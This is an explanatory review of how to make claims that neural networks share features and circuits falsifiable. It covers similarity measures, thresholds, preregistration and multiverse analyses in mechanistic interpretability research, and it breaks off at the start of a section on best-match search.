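# Falsifiable, pre-specified criteria for claims that neural networks share features and circuits

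## What do universality claims say, and why are they hard to refute?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or some text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The neurons' values for a particular input are called activations. Nobody decides in advance what the activations will represent, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, usually one network at a time. This work is slow, so it matters whether a finding about one network holds for others. A universality claim, when fully spelled out, is the claim that a specified population of separately trained networks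 share a given feature, circuit or algorithm.

### Features, circuits, latents and seeds

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents internally. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "dog" and represents "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in its activations. A feature often does not have a neuron to itself. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore look for features as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

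A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", a model with this circuit predicts "urs". The circuit uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. The first head stores at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head uses that information to raise the probability of "urs".

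A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder takes a vector of activations *h* and computes a list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, which set how active each direction is. Its decoder holds the directions themselves and adds them up in those proportions to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, training minimises the average of

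‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, ‖*z*‖₁ is the summed size of the entries of *z*, and λ sets how hard the training pushes for few active directions. Each learned unit of an SAE is a latent. A latent that is active on phrases about music and almost nowhere else is a candidate for a "music" feature. It is only a candidate, because the latent belongs to the SAE and the feature, if there is one, belongs to the network underneath.

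The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, most importantly the initial weights. Two networks trained with the same program and data but different seeds will end up with different weights and, usually, very similar performance. Runs that differ only in seed are the closest replicates anyone can make of a trained network.

### From convergent learning to the universality hypothesis

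Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied such replicates in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same data, from four different random starting points. Each network labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the test images correctly. Networks with such similar scores could still differ internally, so for every neuron in one network the researchers computed how strongly its activations correlated with those of each neuron in the same layer of another network, and kept the best match. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, while others had no match much above a correlation of 0.3. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 was 17 percent in the earliest layer and 92 percent in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably but not others.

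In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks, all labelled speculative. The third is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In support, they pointed to neurons that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in four image models of different design. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would involve characterising several features, showing that the same features form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activity alone would not show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies are different features but are active on much the same photographs.

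The essay calls circuits "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. That prediction tests a claim about one network, not universality. For universality, the essay describes a result that would be extremely strong evidence in favour, in which artificial networks reveal an unknown feature and biologists then find it in brains. It describes no result that would count against universality.

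Later writers split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Bereska and Gavves (2024) give the most explicit wording, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*. Strong universality holds that the same core features and circuits "will universally and consistently arise" in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Weak universality holds that networks generally converge on analogous solutions that follow common underlying principles, while the specific features and circuits can vary with the seed, the architecture and the training settings. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had already made much the same distinction in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Barez and colleagues define the two forms differently. Their weak form says that networks converge on algorithms or recurring computational patterns, and their strong form says that the internal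 representations themselves converge. As a result, a feature that recurs across networks is what Bereska and Gavves's strong form predicts, whereas Barez and colleagues list recurring features as support for the weak form.

### Why neither form is easy to refute

The strong form is hard to refute in practice, even though it covers all networks and a single network without the feature should be enough to refute it. If a team finds curve detectors in nine image models but not in a tenth, a defender of the hypothesis can answer that curve detectors are not "core", that the tenth model's training was not "similar", or that the feature is present but spread over several neurons.

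The last of these answers is awkward because it can be correct. Li and colleagues had to consider it for their own unmatched neurons, which were either unique to one network or had counterparts that one-to-one matching missed. When they used several neurons in one network to predict a neuron in another, about five on average gave what they considered a good compromise between accuracy and simplicity in the earliest layer. From the third layer on, the method worked poorly, for reasons they said they did not fully understand, so the question stayed open for the layers with the fewest matches.

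Then there is the word "similar", or "analogous", which comes without a threshold. The best-known attempt to supply one is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, who compared five language models of the GPT-2 type that differed only in seed. They chose a change of seed as the smallest variation available, hoping to learn roughly how much similarity to expect under larger ones. Their measure, the excess correlation of a neuron *i*, is

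ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here M is the set of the four other models. For each model *m*, maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ is the highest correlation between neuron *i* and any neuron of that model over 100 million tokens of text. The subtracted term is the same maximum after a random rotation of the other model's layers, which mixes the neurons together. It is a null baseline, the score the procedure gives when no individual neurons match.

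Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal when its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1 percent, and in the small one 4.16 percent did. These results are the source of the often-repeated figure of 1 to 5 percent. They are now dated and cover only single neurons in small models of a 2019 design, but the paper's caveat that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal still applies.

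The choice of threshold can change the share of neurons counted as universal almost fivefold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that, three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33 percent of neurons in their small GPT-2 models were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71 percent at 0.5 and 2.41 percent at 0.6. Their figure at 0.5 also differs from the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found at the same threshold, probably because Nandan's group scored each pair of models separately, used a twentieth of the text and looked at an earlier stage of training. Numbers like these can't refute the claim that GPT-2 models share many neurons, or the claim that they share few, because neither claim defines how many neurons count as many.

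The word "networks" is just as vague. Li and colleagues studied four copies of one image classifier, Olah and colleagues a handful of image models, and Gurnee and colleagues mostly GPT-2. Nobody expects a model trained only on text to contain curve detectors, so every reader of the hypothesis restricts it to some population of networks. Because that restriction is unstated, it can be narrowed after a bad result. The choice of networks also affects the results. The small GPT-2 model had more than three times the share of universal neurons that the medium one had, which Gurnee and colleagues found "rather surprising".

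The weak form is even harder to refute because, by definition, it allows features and circuits to vary. Two seeds with different circuits for the same task do not contradict it. A set of networks with no underlying principle in common would, but a sufficiently abstract description will nearly always supply one, and the word "generally" allows for any exceptions. Since both forms are in use, almost any result fits one of them, because matches support the strong form and the weak form allows mismatches.

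This is a fault in how people usually state the weak form, and it can be fixed. Chughtai and colleagues wrote out the whole family of circuits they expected for one mathematical task, so a network that solved the task another way would have counted against their claim.

### Four claims under one name

Much of the remaining confusion comes from not stating how many networks a claim covers. "Analogous features form across models" can mean that some networks share a feature, that most do, or that all do. It can also mean that the feature has the same function in each network that has it, which is a separate question from how many do. These four claims require different evidence.

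| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some networks share the feature | One secure match between two networks | Only a failed search through the whole population |
| Most networks share it | Matches in well over half of a representative sample from a named population | Matches in well under half of such a sample |
| All networks share it | A check of every network in the population, which is rarely possible | One network in the population that clearly lacks it |
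| The shared feature does the same work | Interventions on the feature that have matching effects in each network | Interventions that have different effects despite the match |

The curve detectors in *Zoom In* establish the "some" claim for image models, but people often cite them as if they established "most" or "all". Gurnee and colleagues came nearer to an "all" claim, though only for five models trained with the same recipe. Their measure averages a neuron's matches across the other four models, so a neuron could in principle pass with three excellent matches and one poor one. But among the neurons that passed, the gap between the best-matching and worst-matching models averaged only 0.105, so a neuron with a counterpart in one of the other models tended to have one in all of them.

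Evidence for "the same work" is harder to get, because a correlation shows when a neuron is active but not how the rest of the network uses its output. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several levels at which networks can be similar. For instance, two networks may produce the same outputs through different steps, or hold the same information in different components.

Nandan and colleagues also used ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see how the output changes. Setting all the universal neurons to zero shifted the models' predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons, roughly 95 percent of the total, changed little. This result is striking enough to deserve independent replication. But the experiment measured only the total effect within each model. It did not compare the effect of removing a neuron with the effect of removing its counterpart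 in another model, so it helps show whether universal neurons matter, but not whether matched neurons do the same job.

### How the evidence stands

In a 2026 review, Barez and colleagues judge that weak universality, as they define it, has support from attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales, and that strong universality has less support. The case for strong universality usually rests on similarity metrics, which score how alike two networks' activations are as a whole, and recent studies have found those results to be fragile. Differences in architecture, data or the course of training can all produce networks with divergent representations. Two years earlier, Bereska and Gavves, using their own definitions, had also found evidence for the weak form but not for the strong.

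Rai and colleagues instead assess the evidence separately for features and circuits. They see "no definitive conclusions" on features. The low share of universal neurons may be weak evidence about features, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can hide a feature that the networks do share, and studies that compared SAE latents reported high similarity across models of different architectures and sizes. On circuits, they report "mixed results". Induction heads appear in many language models, and the heads behind some other behaviours emerge in models of different sizes after about the same amount of training text. But networks trained on small mathematical tasks such as modular addition have developed different circuits from different starting weights.

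Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Studies of neurons, SAE latents and attention heads can all be right while reporting very different degrees of sharing, and a head that recurs in many models supports a "most" claim about that head without bearing on an "all" claim about circuits. In other cases, the networks themselves are alike in some ways and different in others. Chughtai and colleagues also called their evidence "mixed", referring to a single set of experiments in which the networks all used one family of circuits, but which members of the family a given network learned was arbitrary.

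## Why fix the criteria before looking at the results?

When a claim leaves words like "similar" and "core" undefined, researchers have to define them after seeing the results, when they know which definitions would support their hypothesis. Most will choose in good faith, but a reader can't tell a fair choice from a convenient one. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the criteria before anyone knows the results. This only helps if some result could contradict the claim, and most universality claims need rewriting to meet that condition.

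### From a vague hypothesis to a testable one

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition. They said the main impediment was a shortage of clear, specific hypotheses with a stated alternative. They also said that researchers seldom checked whether what they measured mattered to the network, and that striking pictures gave a feeling of understanding whether or not they were accurate. They added that many findings were not quantified and that few studies tested whether explanations helped the people they were meant for.

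One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after the network's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that picks out outlines without any access to the network. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked right even when the weights were random.

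Their other example is the neuron that responds selectively to one class of image. Such neurons look important, but ablating them only shows what happens to a network that trained with them, not whether the network needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that they performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. The same caution applies to universality, since a feature could appear in every network without any of them needing it.

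They recommended falsifiable hypotheses, preferably causal ones, such as a prediction that changing the representation in one direction will change the output in a particular way. They also wanted researchers to quantify their methods, compare striking examples with a baseline, be most sceptical of the results that feel most intuitive, and test explanations meant for people on human participants.

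They showed what a better hypothesis looks like by improving one in steps. The very weak version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No experiment could contradict it, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, selective neurons will exist. This prediction can fail, but it gives no baseline for how many would exist by chance, and finding some wouldn't show that they matter. The average version predicts that if selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy.

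The strong version specifies where the damage should appear and how large it should be. Ablating a neuron selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes the rival hypothesis that networks rely more on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing activity along such a direction should do more harm than ablating single neurons.

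The strong version is a large improvement, but it leaves much open. It doesn't specify how many networks to test or how big a drop in accuracy would count, and it includes no comparison with ablating randomly chosen neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also credit it with separating necessity from sufficiency, which seems generous, because both experiments remove something and so test necessity.

### A universality claim on the same ladder

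The adaptation below applies Leavitt and Morcos's ladder to universality, which they did not do themselves. It starts from the claim in *Zoom In* and uses curve detectors as the example. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Very weak: *Analogous features form across models.* Nothing could refute this, for the reasons already given.

The prediction *"If curve detectors are universal, other image classifiers will contain them"* is weak. Olah and colleagues had this kind of evidence, since they found curve detectors in every "non-trivial vision model" they had carefully examined. But someone could still dismiss a model without them as trivial or not carefully examined. And a search through thousands of neurons may well find something that responds to curves by chance.

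An average prediction would be that if most classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, learn curve detectors, then most of ten new ones will contain neurons that respond like the known curve detectors. The two sets of responses to a fixed set of drawn curves must correlate above 0.7. This prediction can fail, but untrained networks might pass the same test, and a match would show only that the neurons respond alike.

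Strong: *In at least eight of ten classifiers trained after the plan becomes public, the best-matching neurons will correlate above 0.7 with the known curve detectors. No untrained network of the same designs will reach that level. In each classifier that passes, ablating the matched neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects more than ablating equally many random neurons from the same layer. If networks spread the feature over several neurons instead, single neurons will fall short of 0.7, but a weighted combination, fitted on half of the images and tested on the other half, will reach it and will pass the same ablation test. If three or fewer classifiers pass in either way, the claim is false for this population. Four to seven leave it undecided.*

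The strong version addresses in advance the excuse that a missing feature is present but spread out. Olah and colleagues had already devised tests that could make the measure stricter. For example, they rotated images and found that one curve detector stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. A neuron that merely responds to round shapes would fail that test.

### The parts of a full criterion

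A full criterion for a universality claim has seven parts.

| Part | What the researchers fix | What can go wrong if they leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The formula for similarity and the inputs they will compute it on | Two measures disagree, and the team reports the one that suits the hypothesis |
| Threshold | The score that counts as a match | "Similar" comes to mean whatever the scores turned out to be |
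| Null baseline | The procedure for finding the score when there is nothing to find, for instance in untrained networks | A high score reflects a thorough search and not a shared feature |
| Held-out models | Which networks will test the claim, and how many | The test repeats the observation that suggested the hypothesis |
| Labelling procedure | Who or what describes each feature, and what they know at the time | Someone who expects a match gives two different features the same name |
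| Causal test | The intervention, and the size and direction of the effect they expect | Features that are active together turn out to do different work |
| Verdict rule | Which results mean support, refutation or neither | Six networks out of ten become "most" for one author and "not universal" for another |

Researchers often omit the held-out models. *Position* (2026), a paper urging AI researchers to study how networks develop during training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't report whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained with a different seed, or in the same model earlier in training.

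Claims that most or all networks share a feature need every part of the criteria fixed in advance, because any part left open gives the researchers a choice to make after seeing the data. A claim that only some networks share a feature needs less to be fixed.

### How much difference a few free choices make

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In psychology they include when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, using the usual significance threshold, at which 5 percent should appear to find one. That rate rose to 9.5 percent when the researcher could report either of two related outcomes or their average, and to 12.6 percent when the researcher could instead drop one of three experimental conditions.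 With four such freedoms combined, it reached 60.7 percent.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were, according to their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song. The first write-up mentioned 20 students, two songs and a statistical adjustment for the age of each student's father. The full version disclosed 34 students, three songs, about ten other measures, and checks of the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was no longer significant. They blamed self-deception rather than dishonesty for results like this. In their view, people who want a result and face an ambiguous decision tend to convince themselves that the convenient option is also the right one.

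Interpretability researchers have at least as many choices to make. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter when researchers look for a circuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". The software represents the model as a graph of 32,491 connections, or edges, and selects those that seem to matter for the task.

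Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. The last column below gives the disagreement that remained when all analysts used the same option for that row's choice. When no choices were standardised, the disagreement was 73.2 percent.

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric: how to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator: what to put in place of the removed edges' contribution | 7 | 70.1% |
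| Discovery objective: the quantity used to judge which edges matter | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold: the cut-off that determines the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption: which altered prompts supply the replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed: which prompts the software samples (not the seed of the model's training) | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablation operators don't use altered prompts, so the registered plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a standard statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

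The measure of disagreement is the flip rate,

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of specifications that produced a statement and n_c is the number that produced statement *c*. The fraction is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to the same statement, so F is the probability that they lead to different ones. With nine possible statements, F could hardly exceed 89 percent, and Mahale had set 20 percent in advance as the level that would show a problem. The two most common statements contradicted each other. One, with 41.1 percent of specifications, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the other, with 28.5 percent, to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

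Mahale found that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of the edges that appeared in either one. Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate more than standardising anything else did, but the rate was still 59.4 percent.

A comparison with random circuits shows that a summary number can mislead. Mahale drew random sets of edges of the same sizes as the discovered circuits and converted them into statements in the same way. Their flip rate was 67.7 percent, which made the random circuits look more consistent than the discovered ones. But a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the model, so such sets always lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5 percent compared with 42.3 percent for the random ones. So the discovery methods do better than random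 selection, but analysts who agreed on size would still disagree too often to meet the 20 percent standard.

The figure of about 27 percent probably better reflects how unstable the findings are. Much of the 73.2 percent arises because circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and the statements mention size. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy among the smallest circuits was around 51 percent, so a careful analyst might have rejected many of them. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

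Two analyses of a single network can share just 4 percent of their edges, so low overlap between circuits from two networks is evidence that the networks differ only if it is lower than the overlap between repeated analyses of one network. A team free to choose its specification after seeing the results could probably find support for universality or against it.

### Does the remedy carry over from psychology?

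Psychologists responded to their false positives with larger samples, pre-registration and Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the experiment is run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the parallel with interpretability. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people, and found signals that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, SAEs, circuit discovery and several other interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

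The paper recommends testing findings against randomised networks and reporting uncertainty, and it lists pre-registration among the practices that would help knowledge accumulate. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over psychologists, because they can easily randomise a network, which psychologists can't do to a person. But some of their problems are more fundamental than the one in the salmon study. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and writing a plan in advance won't determine which is right.

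The record of pre-registration in psychology and medicine is also mixed. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) reviews evidence that pre-registration reduces publication bias and makes it harder to adjust an analysis until it succeeds, but only to the extent that plans are detailed and researchers follow them. In one survey, about half of pre-registered psychology experiments failed to report every hypothesis in the plan. In *New paper*, a post about a review he wrote with colleagues, Lakens (2024) concedes that there are too many unknowns to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He mainly argues that a registered plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. That reason applies equally to interpretability, regardless of how well pre-registration has worked in other fields.

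### Is interpretability too young for this?

Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* gives the best case that fixing criteria early can be a mistake, although they are not arguing against pre-registration itself. Testing one hypothesis against another works well when researchers know roughly which hypotheses are plausible. Interpretability researchers don't, just as a physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn also warn against defining a metric, assuming that it tracks some property, and then measuring it with great rigour. In their own work, summary statistics made a method for training SAEs look promising, and they found that the statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

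Olah and Jermyn propose looking for patterns too complex to be noise or an artefact of the method, rather than using statistical tests. One of their examples is the pattern of weights between curve detectors. They argue that such a pattern is convincing even if the researcher picked it out from hundreds of dull ones.

A hand-picked example can show that a feature exists, but a hand-picked sample can't show that most networks share it, because it can't provide an estimate of a proportion. Much of the disagreement about fixing criteria in advance therefore goes away if researchers separate exploration from confirmation. Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to keep exploring, provided they reported the work as exploration or followed it with an exact repeat of whatever had worked. Lakens would not ask for pre-registration of exploratory research, and instead suggests open lab notebooks,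 robustness checks and independent replication. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its framework.

The warning about metrics is harder to answer. Fixing a correlation threshold in advance achieves little if correlation is a poor guide to whether two features are the same. In a similar debate in psychology, *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that registering the test doesn't strengthen a weak link. A sensible approach is to develop the measure on networks that won't be used in the test, and to fix it only once it can tell known matches from known mismatches.

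Another worry is that a badge for preregistered work would discourage exploration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed bringing preregistration to natural language processing. In response, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) set out the arguments for and against as a dialogue. It ended by favouring preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where a false positive would have serious consequences, and by recommending that researchers be able to relabel a study as exploratory if it changed course. By that standard, a claim that a safety tool will work on models nobody has checked would need preregistration, but an early comparison of two networks would not.

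### Arbitrary thresholds and single plans

Any threshold for a match is partly arbitrary, but it can still be useful if researchers don't change it after seeing the results. Simmons and colleagues took this view of rules for when to stop collecting data, calling the rule itself "secondary" as long as researchers chose it beforehand and reported it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical thresholds in advance and credits them with making failures "sharp instead of negotiable".

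This justifies keeping to a threshold, but it doesn't make a result that depends on the exact threshold more convincing. Researchers can therefore name one threshold for the verdict and also report the results at others. Mahale did so for the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits, and the flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 percent under every alternative set of boundaries. The share of universal neurons in GPT-2 would not stay this stable if the threshold changed.

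Maziarz raises the more serious problem that even a perfect plan commits a team to one of many defensible analyses. Journals reward novelty, so teams have a reason to register whichever analysis they expect to contradict earlier work, a practice he calls pre-hacking. Published results could therefore contradict each other even if every team followed its plan honestly. Mahale's results suggest this could easily happen in circuit research, since two teams that each registered one of those specifications would usually have ended up with different statements.

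Researchers can register a set of analyses and a rule for interpreting them together. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, and Mahale's study is an example. Its rule accepts a statement at a tolerance α if at least 1 − α of the specifications agree on it. The loosest tolerance required 80 percent agreement, and the most common statement reached 41.1 percent, so the rule accepted none. A study of universality could similarly report the share of defensible specifications under which a match between two networks holds.

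In a multiverse analysis, somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and a team could raise agreement by adding near-duplicate analyses. Pooled figures can also mislead, as they did for the random circuits, so researchers also need to show the results within groups.

### Plans written after a private look

A team can also run its experiments first and then register a prediction of the results. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Hippocrates who studies ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could form his hypotheses on one soldier and test them on the other nine, or he could look at all ten, register what he saw and then go back to the same data. A clinical trial has to be registered before the first patient receives treatment. Søgaard and colleagues see no comparable deadline in language research, where most studies reuse existing data. Much interpretability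 research also lacks one, since anyone can download GPT-2 and experiment on it in private before registering a prediction.

Dated records give some evidence that the criteria came before the results. Before the main run, Mahale put the analysis plan in a public code repository as a tagged commit (a saved version of the files). Mahale had also written two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. A separate file, which could only be added to, recorded every departure from the plan and whether the decision came before or after the relevant result. Mahale also disclosed a small trial run that preceded the final plan. These records make it harder to misreport what was planned and when, but they can't prove that nobody looked at results earlier. The date on a commit comes from the author's own computer, so it is stronger evidence if a public host or registry logged it independently.

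A better safeguard for universality research is to train the test networks after registering the plan, because nobody can have looked inside networks that didn't exist yet. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends something similar for ordinary machine learning, where researchers would register once before training and again before testing, and use the test set only once. Training ten new networks is affordable for small image classifiers and small language models, but few groups could do it for a large language model. The rest would have to test their claims on existing models, and readers would have to trust that they had not already looked inside them.

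## When do two features count as a match?

Researchers who look for the same feature in two places usually compare SAE latents. They need a similarity measure, a way to search for each latent's counterpart, and a threshold the best candidate must reach. Each choice can change the share of features that appear to recur.

### Three measures of similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for comparing latents from two SAEs trained at the same location in one network. For an input *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the network's activations at that location, and let *z*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ 0 be the activity of latent *j*. The latent adds *z*ⱼ(*x*)*d*ⱼ to the SAE's reconstruction of *h*(*x*), where *d*ⱼ is the latent's decoder direction and has length 1.

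Decoder similarity compares the two directions:

s_dec(j, k) = ⟨dⱼ, dₖ⟩

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

Activation similarity compares the inputs on which the latents are active:

ρ_act(j, k) = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²])

E is the average over inputs. The measure is 0 if the two latents are never active together, and 1 if their activities are always in the same proportion.

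Causal similarity compares what the latents do to the output. Let F be the rest of the network, which turns the activations into an output such as a score for each possible next token. Ablating latent *j* changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F(h(x) − zⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(h(x))

and the similarity of two such changes is

s_caus(j, k) = E⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

The score is 1 when the two ablations change the output in the same direction and in a fixed proportion on every input, and −1 when they change it in opposite directions.

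### How far the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. Suppose the activations always lie along a single direction *g* and vary only in amount. An SAE could reconstruct every input exactly using one latent for amounts up to 2 and another for amounts above 2, both with *g* as their decoder direction. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. If *g* represented how hot the weather in a text is, one latent would mean "mild" and the other "hot".

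The opposite can also happen. Suppose the activations always contain equal amounts of two orthogonal directions, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and one latent has *g*₁ as its decoder direction while the other has *g*₂. The two latents activate equally on every input, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

Both examples use two latents of one SAE, but the same problem arises when comparing SAEs. If a second SAE learned the same "mild" and "hot" latents, the original "mild" latent would have a cosine of exactly 1 with both of them, so the decoder directions could not be used to identify the right match.

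Causal similarity depends on both of the other properties. If F is linear, meaning the output changes in proportion to the activations, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after F transforms them. In that case, latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, however similar their directions are.

The transformation can also reverse a match. Suppose two latents have directions *u* + 0.1*v* and *u* − 0.1*v*, where *u* and *v* are at right angles and have equal length. Their cosine is 0.98, which would pass any threshold in use. But if the later layers respond only to *v*, the two latents have exactly opposite effects.

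These are constructed cases, and the tests by decoder direction and by correlated activity conflict much less in trained SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They measured the share of latents in each model's 4,096-latent SAE that had a counterpart in every larger one. The share was 72.6 percent by direction and 59.7 percent by activity for Google's Gemini embedding model, and 69.4 and 66.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron model. The two tests may pass different latents even when the totals are similar, so a careful study would report how many pass each test and how many pass both.

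Two latents that agree in direction may still function differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), 208 of 512 strong matches at one layer of DINOv2, an image model, failed an ablation-based test.

### Comparing latents from different networks

A decoder direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the activations it describes. Within one layer of one network, every SAE uses the same coordinates, so the cosine between two decoder directions is meaningful. But the 17th coordinate of one network doesn't correspond to the 17th coordinate of another, even if the two networks differ only in seed. If one layer has 768 coordinates and the other has 1,024, the cosine is undefined. A low raw cosine between latents from different networks is not evidence against universality, because identical features would usually produce one too.

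The simplest remedy is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare the latents' activity. This measure, activation similarity, requires only the two latents' activities on each input, so the networks don't have to share coordinates. Li and colleagues compared neurons in image classifiers this way, and Gurnee and colleagues did the same in language models. If two language models split text into tokens differently, researchers also need a rule for matching token positions.

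The result then depends partly on the choice of inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs trained on a very small language model and found that, for the same SAEs, the average mismatch was 2.57 percent larger on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference is small, but it appeared in all ten pairs. If a plan does not specify the texts, a team could choose the more favourable set.

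The alternative is to learn a translation between the two activation spaces. If *T* is the matrix that best predicts network B's activations from network A's, researchers can rescale the translated direction *Td*ⱼ to length 1 and compare it with a direction *d*ₖ in network B. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, to move whole SAEs between language models of different sizes. The paper concluded that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces.

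Fitting a map like this can also create similarity, because the map has so many adjustable numbers. One that links 768 coordinates to 1,024 has 786,432 in its matrix alone. Researchers should fit the map on one set of texts, then freeze it and compare latents on a different set. They should also fit a map to a network with random weights, to see how much agreement the fitting produces without any learned features.

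A third way to match features is to compare their effects on the output. This is possible when two language models have the same vocabulary, because a change in the score for a token such as "urs" then means the same thing in both.

### Best match or one-to-one match?

Best-match search takes each latent in one SAE and finds the latent in the other with the highest similarity:

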